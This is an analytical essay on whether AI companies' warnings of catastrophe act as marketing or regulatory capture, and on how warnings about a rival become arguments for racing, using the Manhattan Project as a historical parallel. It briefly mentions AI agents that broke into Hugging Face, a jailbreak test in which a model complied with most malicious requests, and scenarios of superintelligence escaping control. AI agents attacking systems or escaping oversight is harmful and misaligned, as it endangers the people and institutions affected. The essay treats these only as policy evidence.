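The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in 2023 and cast executives who wanted government protection from competitors as the bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI companies that would have to follow the rules, so it has a commercial interest too. With AI, the same person can also play both parts. An executive who sincerely fears superintelligence and owns a large share of a company trying to build it may not know which motive makes them prefer one rule to another.

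### Danger as advertising

Soon after the extinction statement of May 2023, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing", though he knew many of the signers and thought most of them were sincere. A business owner who hears that AI could end humanity may mainly conclude that competitors who use it will get ahead.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, build a theory around this idea. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the media exaggerate a minor incident, politicians and experts condemn a marginal group, and the government introduces controls that outlast the panic. They argue that AI reverses the usual roles, because the people who run and finance AI companies spread the alarm themselves, and its target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own product. A warning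 that the product could destroy civilisation then, they write, "implicitly certifies its immense power".

Luccioni and LaCroix support their charge that the warnings serve as marketing with headlines, public statements and earlier scholarship. This evidence shows that executives issue such warnings, but they don't measure whether customers bought more or investors paid more as a result. They also call company leaders the primary proponents of catastrophic warnings, which understates the role of academics such as Bengio.

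AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published a similar argument in April 2026. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of its reactors. AI companies may act differently because of what they sell. While the possibility of a meltdown doesn't make a reactor generate more electricity, an AI model that can break into a bank's computers can also find the weaknesses that the bank needs to fix, so a warning about AI can plausibly double as an advertisement.

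Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security when it forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks. The paper doesn't connect the order with Anthropic's warnings, but officials who believe such warnings can clearly stop a company from selling its product.

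### Future harms and present ones

Kayser-Bril's main charge is that AI companies distract from discrimination and deepfakes by talking about a future catastrophe that makes them look small. He argues that this differs from the tobacco industry's method. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

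Kayser-Bril supports this with a timeline. Government documents on AI, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, never listed societal collapse among the risks, he writes. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

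The timeline is weaker evidence than it seems. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, had already mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines could drive humans extinct, though it concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. ChatGPT also came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, which gave officials their own reason to reconsider. Even if AI executives wanted to distract European lawmakers from regulating them, the AI Act that the EU passed in 2024 kept rules on present harms such as discrimination in hiring and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including the risk assessments, adversarial tests and incident reports that Business Standard lists. The Commission proposed its main delays to the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

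Kayser-Bril infers the intention behind the strategy. He doubts the executives agreed on it in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked. Historians of tobacco can judge intentions much better, because lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

American experience also fits poorly with the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it has passed no law on AI catastrophes. Hoes and Gilardi likewise found no consistent distraction in their experiments with ordinary people.

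Calo made a more modest argument, that money and attention are limited. He expected work on extinction risk to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, which would cost companies much less than fixing biased systems. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but Sanders has since introduced a bill that could dissolve companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart make a version of the complaint that suits 2026 better. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but want Congress to create an agency that also deals with competition, surveillance and data protection, because a law limited to frontier safety would not address those problems.

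### Rules that only large firms can afford

The charge of regulatory capture depends most on details, as Yandle's model suggests. Luccioni and LaCroix say only that licences, computing thresholds and costly paperwork "may" favour established companies, depending on their design.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the White House on AI, is much less cautious. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) repeats the remark in a sympathetic account of his campaign. He had earlier called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said people were exaggerating them without evidence.

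A year later, Sacks attacked a specific rule. He wrote on 17 October 2026 that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier AI. Leading models now use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times that threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) includes the opening of his post, in which he concedes that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

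A rough calculation shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. The price of a single training run is then:

| Operations | Chip-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion |

A start-up with good investors could spend $14 million on a training run, but very few companies could spend $1.4 billion. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. But Anthropic may have chosen 10^25 operations for reasons other than hurting rivals, since the EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than that poses systemic risk.

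Legislators can avoid most of the harm to start-ups by adding a revenue test, as California did when it exempted developers with lower revenue from most of SB 53's duties. A company that supports that exemption can't be using the law to drive out start-ups, though it may still like a law that suits its existing practices.

Sacks said less about overriding state law, which was probably the advantage that mattered most to large companies. The leaked Anthropic draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. He and Sacks had opposite reasons to dislike the draft, since Mowshowitz worries that AI companies do too little about safety and Sacks worries that governments will do too much.

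### What the warners give up

The most common reply to these charges is that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Academics can gain attention and research money from a frightening subject, but these rewards are small compared with a founder's shares.

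The warnings are also older than the products, since Turing, Wiener and Good gave theirs before there were chatbots to sell. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points to his work on AI risk in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. That work shows an early interest in safety, but the paper he cites was about accidents far less severe than human extinction, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

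A third reply is that caution costs money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September pause as "a real competitive cost". Neither company gives a figure in those passages. Outsiders who see that a product is late can't tell when the company would otherwise have released it.

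### Which rules the companies backed

Conduct is better evidence than essays, and the four largest American developers have behaved quite differently:

| Proposed rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Thought the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| Ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | Had earlier asked for federal rules to override state ones | Opposed it | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |
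| The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |

The entries on Google's and Meta's lobbying for the freeze come from a Financial Times report. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements by meeting federal or European ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei described transparency laws and chip export controls as all that had felt possible until then, and admitted that they were not enough. Export controls may well be good safety policy, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

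That summer Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers largely regulate themselves. Altman and Musk praised the idea. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China caught up.

The money mostly came from people who wanted fewer rules. In their disclosures for 2025, Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, with Google in between. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so its total exaggerates the difference. The sums for elections were larger:

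- Leading the Future, a group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money.
- Meta was putting $65 million into state elections, the New York Times reported in February 2026.
- Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

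These figures are early, and the totals for the whole election are probably higher. Even so, they make it hard to believe that frightening the public is the industry's main way of getting the laws it wants. Meta, which has warned about extinction less than its rivals, has spent the most.

Anthropic's record is consistent with sincerity, but it could also be that of a company that can afford safety rules and wants its rivals to have them too. OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its warnings, because Altman signed the extinction statement and his company then opposed SB 1047, the best-known bill against mass-casualty risks. Regulatory capture doesn't explain that opposition very well, since the bill would mainly have covered models that few small rivals could afford to train. OpenAI may simply not have wanted California to regulate it.

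### The reactions to 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model and asked Congress for binding rules on testing and pace. Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to superintelligence. Anthropic had listed on Nasdaq eleven days earlier and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

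Anthropic's share price is weak evidence for or against the charge that its warnings are marketing. The shares rose about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, while Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites CNBC for a rise of 5%. But the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy them, and the blogger says he can't tell how much the essay contributed. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company seriously.

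The same blogger's stronger objection is that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Five weeks later, it presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety. Outsiders also can't confirm the original date or the new one. He still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because of that risk, and because companies have little reason to invent bad news for prospective investors.

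Sacks renewed his attack the same day, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. He wrote that a start-up that adapts a freely available model above the threshold "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* (2026), a Korean opinion piece, quotes his English accurately but omits "presumably" from its translation, which turns a guess about a draft bill into a statement of fact. Critics' claims lose their hedges just as experts' warnings do. The columnist also finds the timing suspicious, because Google had just released a model that reportedly beat Claude in several areas, and a company with a shrinking lead has an obvious interest in asking everyone to slow down.

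Parts of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for damage even when they follow the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company that cared only about its own advantage would ask for the reverse. His position on state law is also less favorable to companies than the leaked October draft suggested. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now opposes broad federal preemption. Public criticism or the election may have changed his mind. Democrats take over both chambers in January, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and a company that expects regulation has good reason to offer a draft early.

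Other critics thought the proposals were too weak. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote, in a message reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), and he again called for a ban. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's version gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would check compliance. OpenAI's version also relies partly on a measurement that the company itself proposed. Brockman was now asking for limits that companies would set among themselves, which is consistent with his having helped to pay for a campaign against state regulation.

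### Whether companies can simply slow down

Sacks had already given a shorter answer in September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing. According to Bolt's summary in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told AI companies that they don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

This is true of any one company, as Anthropic's delay shows. It is also a fair test of the measures a company can take alone, such as letting outside evaluators in. Anthropic has done that. But on its own it will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

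The usual defence of that gap is that a company waiting alone would lose customers to its rivals. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A joint slowdown would solve this, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they might need the government's permission after all. Sacks's reply answers a company that blames Washington for its own speed, but not one that asks for the same rule to bind everyone.

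### What a motive can tell a legislator

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI is dangerous, and then hears a company say that it is. If the company would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, the legislator's estimate should rise only to about 11%. An academic who would give the warning 50% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't should raise it to about 36%. (The numbers are invented.)

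A company's motive to warn makes its warning less informative, but the warning still doesn't lower the estimate of the danger. A legislator who treats the motive as proof that the danger is fake overcorrects, and would do better to look for evidence the company doesn't control, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Companies' advice on remedies calls for more caution than their warnings, because companies know which rules they can afford. A legislator could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still ask people without shares in Anthropic or OpenAI to choose the computing threshold and the measurement. Advice from investors in start-ups calls for the same caution, because they would gain from a threshold so high that it covers almost nobody.

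## How a warning becomes a reason to build the technology first

A legislator can believe every word of a warning and still want the government to build the dangerous thing as fast as it can. This usually happens when someone adds a rival. If a hostile country may build the technology anyway, restraint at home won't remove the danger, and getting there first may look safer. (Good's opening sentence, which called for early construction, didn't even need a rival.)

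### The build-or-hold comparison

The reasoning is easier to check with numbers. Let q be the chance that the rival builds the technology, and r the loss if the rival alone has it. Holding back then has an expected cost of q × r. Let a be the expected loss from one's own programme, including accidents and misuse. Building is the better choice if

q × r > a, or equivalently q > a/r

If a is 10 and r is 40, the threshold is 25%. A government should then build if it gives the rival a 30% chance, but hold back if it gives the rival a 20% chance.

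Now suppose experts discover that the technology is twice as dangerous in anyone's hands. Both losses double, to 20 and 80, and the threshold is still 0.25. The warning is much louder, but the better choice is the same as before. Other kinds of warning do change it:

| What the new warning claims | a | r | Threshold (a/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Twice as dangerous in anyone's hands | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
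| Twice as dangerous in the rival's hands | 10 | 80 | 0.125 |
| A further loss of 30, whoever builds it | 40 | 70 | 0.57 |

A warning that nobody can control superintelligence resembles the last row. A machine that escapes does much the same damage whoever built it, so going first would make sense only if a government were fairly sure that its rival will build. A warning about dictators with superintelligent weapons is more like the third row. Someone who says only that AI could be catastrophic hasn't told the audience which row applies.

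The most important omission from this comparison is that a country's own programme can make its rival more likely to build. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of building if the country holds back, and the country would suffer a loss of 40 if only the rival had the technology. The expected loss from holding back is then 0.4 × 40 = 16. Building brings a loss of 10, plus another 10 if both countries end up with the technology and start an arms race. If the rival's chance of building stays at 40%, the expected loss from building is 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14, so the country should build. If the programme frightens the rival and raises that chance to 90%, the expected loss is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so the country should hold back.

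The rival can do the same calculation. If both governments have a threshold of 25%, and each looks at the other's laboratories and guesses there is a 50% chance that the other will build, both will build. This can happen even if each would have held back had it trusted the other to do so.

The comparison also assumes that going first removes the danger from the rival. Having a bomb may deter a rival from using its own, but an American superintelligence wouldn't necessarily stop a Chinese one from escaping a year later. Governments also have more than two choices. They can improve their defences, negotiate, or spy on the rival to get a better estimate of q. They can also start a programme and stop it if q falls, which was possible in principle with the atomic bomb.

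### A possible German bomb

Einstein wrote cautiously about the atomic bomb in the letter he signed on 2 August 1939, which people often describe as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it. He worked on the letter with the physicist Leo Szilard, and the full text is in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*. Einstein thought a nuclear chain reaction was almost certain in the near future, but he called a bomb "conceivable—though much less certain" and thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that President Franklin Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with physicists, secure uranium ore and find money for experiments, partly from private donors. He mentioned Germany only at the end, noting that it had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American work.

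In his letter to Roosevelt, Einstein didn't ask him to build a bomb or write that the United States had to build one before Germany did. Roosevelt could easily infer both, and later summaries add them. The Bulletin's introduction describes the letter as advice to begin work on nuclear weapons immediately, while Letters of Note's *Einstein's One Great Mistake* (2009) describes it as a warning that a bomb "was indeed possible". Roosevelt responded by forming a committee under the physicist Lyman Briggs. It moved slowly, and its first grant for experiments was $6,000.

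Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the complete argument for building first in the spring of 1940. The reasoning of Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, has four steps:

1. A uranium bomb would be practically irresistible, and no shelter could protect large numbers of people from it.
2. Germany might already be developing one, because the theory was in print.
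3. The best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.
4. Separating enough uranium would take several months at best, so Britain couldn't wait until it knew that Germany had a bomb.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls thought an atomic bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. They still wanted production to begin as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb.

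The argument works even if q is fairly low, and Frisch and Peierls didn't claim to know q. They thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had had the idea. To find out, they suggested watching German purchases of uranium, the Czech mines and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separation. They also saw that their own work could raise q, and wrote that the report had to stay secret because a rumour might "set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

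The following year the British government's MAUD Committee (1941) confirmed that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, where Frisch and Peierls had guessed one pound, and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, though it now doubted that heavy water had much immediate military use.

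But the committee's case for the work no longer depended on Germany. It argued that even if the war ended first, the effort would not be wasted unless every country disarmed, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon. The rival was now any country that might ever build a bomb, so over a long enough period q was close to 1, and defeating Germany could not lower it much.

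The report changed minds in the United States. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, it helped the American bomb effort "turn the corner", and British discussions of it probably first alerted Soviet intelligence. Frisch and Peierls had feared that a rumour would spread in Germany, but the news went to Moscow, and the effort to counter Germany helped to make the Soviet Union a rival.

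In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) told the American government that explosive fission deserved study because it might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. The committee didn't mention Germany when it gave this reason. The US Army took over the work in 1942, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion.

### After the German threat ended

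Many scientists still saw the bomb as an answer to Hitler. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Britain, had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to stop Germany from using one. He never imagined using it, even against the Germans, according to his 1985 memoir, which Miller (2005) quotes on a blog.

*Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling this four decades later and didn't vouch for the exact words. By the end of 1944 it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

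Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Others had also joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat asked some of them why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory was right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. He couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving, because the security chief at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss his reasons. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

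In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven of the project's scientists in Chicago sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said the "compelling reason" for building the bomb so quickly had been the fear that Germany could build one and would have no moral constraints on using it. It recommended showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any military use.

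They were now mainly concerned about the coming arms race. They expected it to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) If international control proved impossible, they wanted to delay revealing the bomb, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly and without knowing that the bomb worked. Using it would remove that doubt and raise q. They also rejected the argument that taxpayers deserved a return on their money, pointing out that the country had large stocks of poison gas and didn't use them.

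Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the report as arguing that only international control could stop a race. The government's scientific advisers considered a demonstration but saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

Szilard tried once more on 17 July, the day after the first test, with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He and 69 co-signers wrote that the original condition no longer held. They had feared an atomic attack to which the only defence might be a counterattack, but "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms and refused to surrender, but they didn't ask him to end the project. They also warned of a future in which rival powers held such weapons without any control. President Harry Truman probably didn't see the petition before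 the bombs fell in August.

Einstein said later that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail, but the letter was reasonable given what he knew in 1939. If the programme went wrong, it did so in late 1944 and 1945, when officials had better information about Germany but no obligation to act on it. By then they had spent most of the money, the war with Japan was still going on, and at least Groves had another rival in mind.

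### Calls for a state AI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be running its own project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever built, and that authoritarian governments could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. Aschenbrenner thought China had a clear path to competing once its leaders took the technology seriously.

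Aschenbrenner also warned that the risks would be greatest in a tight race, when each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. He concluded that every month of lead would matter for safety. The fear of accidents thus became another reason to go faster, at least until the lead was long enough to use some of it for caution.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission wanted Congress to authorize the executive branch to sign long-term contracts with leading AI companies. Though only advice, the recommendation was a much more complete draft mandate than most expert warnings, because it specified who would act, what they would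 do and where the money would come from.

A year later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models, and to apply them to problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. It didn't tell anyone to build AGI. Its aims included national security, scientific discovery, energy and productivity, and the government could have written nearly all of it without ever hearing a warning about extinction.

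People who compare an AI programme to the Manhattan Project may therefore mean only that it is large and urgent. A better way to tell whether danger justifies a programme is to ask what would happen to its stated reason if the rival gave up:

| Proposal or programme | Main stated reason | Would the reason survive if the rival gave up? |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Germany may get a bomb that only another bomb can deter | No |
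| MAUD Committee, 1941 | No country would want to be without such a weapon | Yes, unless everyone disarmed |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Dictators may get superintelligence | Mostly no |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | China may reach AGI first | Mostly no |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Science, energy, productivity and American dominance in AI | Mostly yes |

Prestige complicates the test because it also depends on having a rival. Few Americans in the 1960s thought a Soviet cosmonaut on the moon would endanger them, but the United States still paid to get there first. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He could have meant security, money or glory, so it is hard to say what evidence would change his mind.

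### How much lead there is to spend

Amodei was making the argument about a rival before he called for pacing. In The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote that AI would probably become the most powerful and strategic technology in history, and urged the incoming administration to strengthen export controls. That December, Tarun Chhabra, who handles national security policy at Anthropic, made a similar argument to a Senate committee, calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

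In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it means giving up the benefits or leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. He therefore wants companies to keep building, but more slowly.

According to Bauschard's summary in *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. He also thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts the American lead at "at least several months" and acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. If the lead is six months and the alignment work takes eighteen, slowing down in democracies alone would leave the companies a year short.

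They could get the missing year by widening the lead or by persuading China to slow down too. In its paper, Anthropic favours the first, and claims that tighter export controls and measures against copying American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't treat talks as an alternative, because it expects China to be easier to deal with when the United States is far ahead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei likewise denied that export controls conflict with his concern about races, and said he worried about the two countries being equally matched.

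A longer lead over China makes AI safer only if companies use the extra time to be careful. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete with one another even if they were two years ahead of China. A law that made them all wait could prevent this, so Amodei's proposals for domestic rules are essential to his case.

Amodei also assumes that an American programme is safer than a Chinese one. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks. Anthropic's paper offers some support for the first claim. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards,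 compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are mostly about misuse by people and are little evidence of which country's models are more likely to escape control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence supports hurrying less. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. With a gap that wide, modest safety rules would reduce the lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes this argument, with a guess that outside audits and location checks for chips would add perhaps another 1% to the burden of existing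 proposals. Even if the guess is several times too low, audits wouldn't decide the race. A long pause might, though according to the post, most people who want one want China to take part.

### Critics of the race argument

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University criticised the language of an AI race and distinguished three dangers. First, talk of a race may make governments insecure and discourage cooperation, even if nobody is racing. Second, an actual race may lead developers to cut corners on safety and may end in conflict. Third, the winner may hold too much power. The simple comparison leaves out the first danger, since a speech about beating China can raise q before anyone has built anything.

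In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American claims of a race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China was racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the people who made such claims. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the next day with the message "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, Andreessen had called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Both men stood to gain from government support or lighter rules.

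Within two months Wang had also co-written one of the best-known arguments against a Manhattan Project for AI, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued that rivals would try to stop the United States from building a machine that could dominate or destroy them. China might hack the project, or even bomb its data centres. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", because each side could sabotage the other's attempt. They still wanted the United States to compete by making its own chips and keeping the best ones from terrorists and other hostile groups, so Wang could support both the advertisement and the paper without contradicting himself.

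The chance of an attack should count against building. Bauschard cites a report from Foreign Policy magazine's research arm that raises a similar possibility. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, before the American advantage became permanent. The wide lead that Anthropic hopes for, which is supposed to prevent such a conflict, could then provoke it.

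An obvious objection is that sabotage deters only if each side can see the other's projects in time and knows which ones matter. A government that can't tell a dangerous training run from a commercial one might attack the wrong project or overlook the dangerous one. The argument also doesn't show that restraint is safe. If China could stop an American project by sabotage, the United States could presumably do the same to a Chinese one, but it would need some AI capability of its own to keep up.

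*Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that trying to win would lead to disaster even if American superintelligence were certain to remain obedient and in the right hands. It asks American readers to imagine that China were about to win instead. Readers who would want their government to do almost anything to stop a Chinese project have some idea of how Chinese officials may see an American one.

Other critics question how large r is. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins, because they can turn it into a lasting strategic advantage. Bauschard doubts that a better model amounts to military dominance. A country still has to mine the minerals, build the drones and train the crews, and it can lead in one of these while trailing in the others. Anthropic's paper itself warns that the word "race"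 can suggest a finish line that doesn't exist. r is much smaller if the loser can catch up within a year than if the winner keeps its advantage for good, unless the winner can do irreversible harm in the meantime.

### What China appears to want

The race argument combines three claims about China, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The Chinese government wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and according to Anthropic's paper, it has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The Chinese military is also buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

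It is less clear that the Chinese state is racing towards superintelligence. Its AI+ Initiative concentrates on getting AI into the economy and public administration, as Anthropic also acknowledges in its paper. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Companies may build superintelligence even if the government mainly wants practical uses such as factory robots, so the state's priorities are only a partial guide to what gets built.

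The claim that China would use a lead to dominate the world matters most for r and has the least direct evidence, since no country has been in that position. Anthropic's paper cites automated surveillance and repression in Xinjiang and China's export of such technology, which show what the government does to its own citizens and sells to others. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, a personal blog post, Panickssery accepts that China is illiberal but quotes Henry Kissinger's view that it doesn't try to convert other countries to its institutions. A government can still coerce its neighbours without wanting to convert them. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* sensibly concludes that the answer depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle. Experts on AI are no better placed to judge that than anyone else.

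Chinese state media have interpreted American caution as part of the competition. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a China Daily article that calls Amodei's proposal a coordinated play "to blunt China's AI advance". The China Daily article objects to a global safety framework that excludes China. The second step of Amodei's proposal does exclude it, but the third asks democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The China Daily article also calls for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and Chinese regulators acknowledge that AI could go beyond human control.

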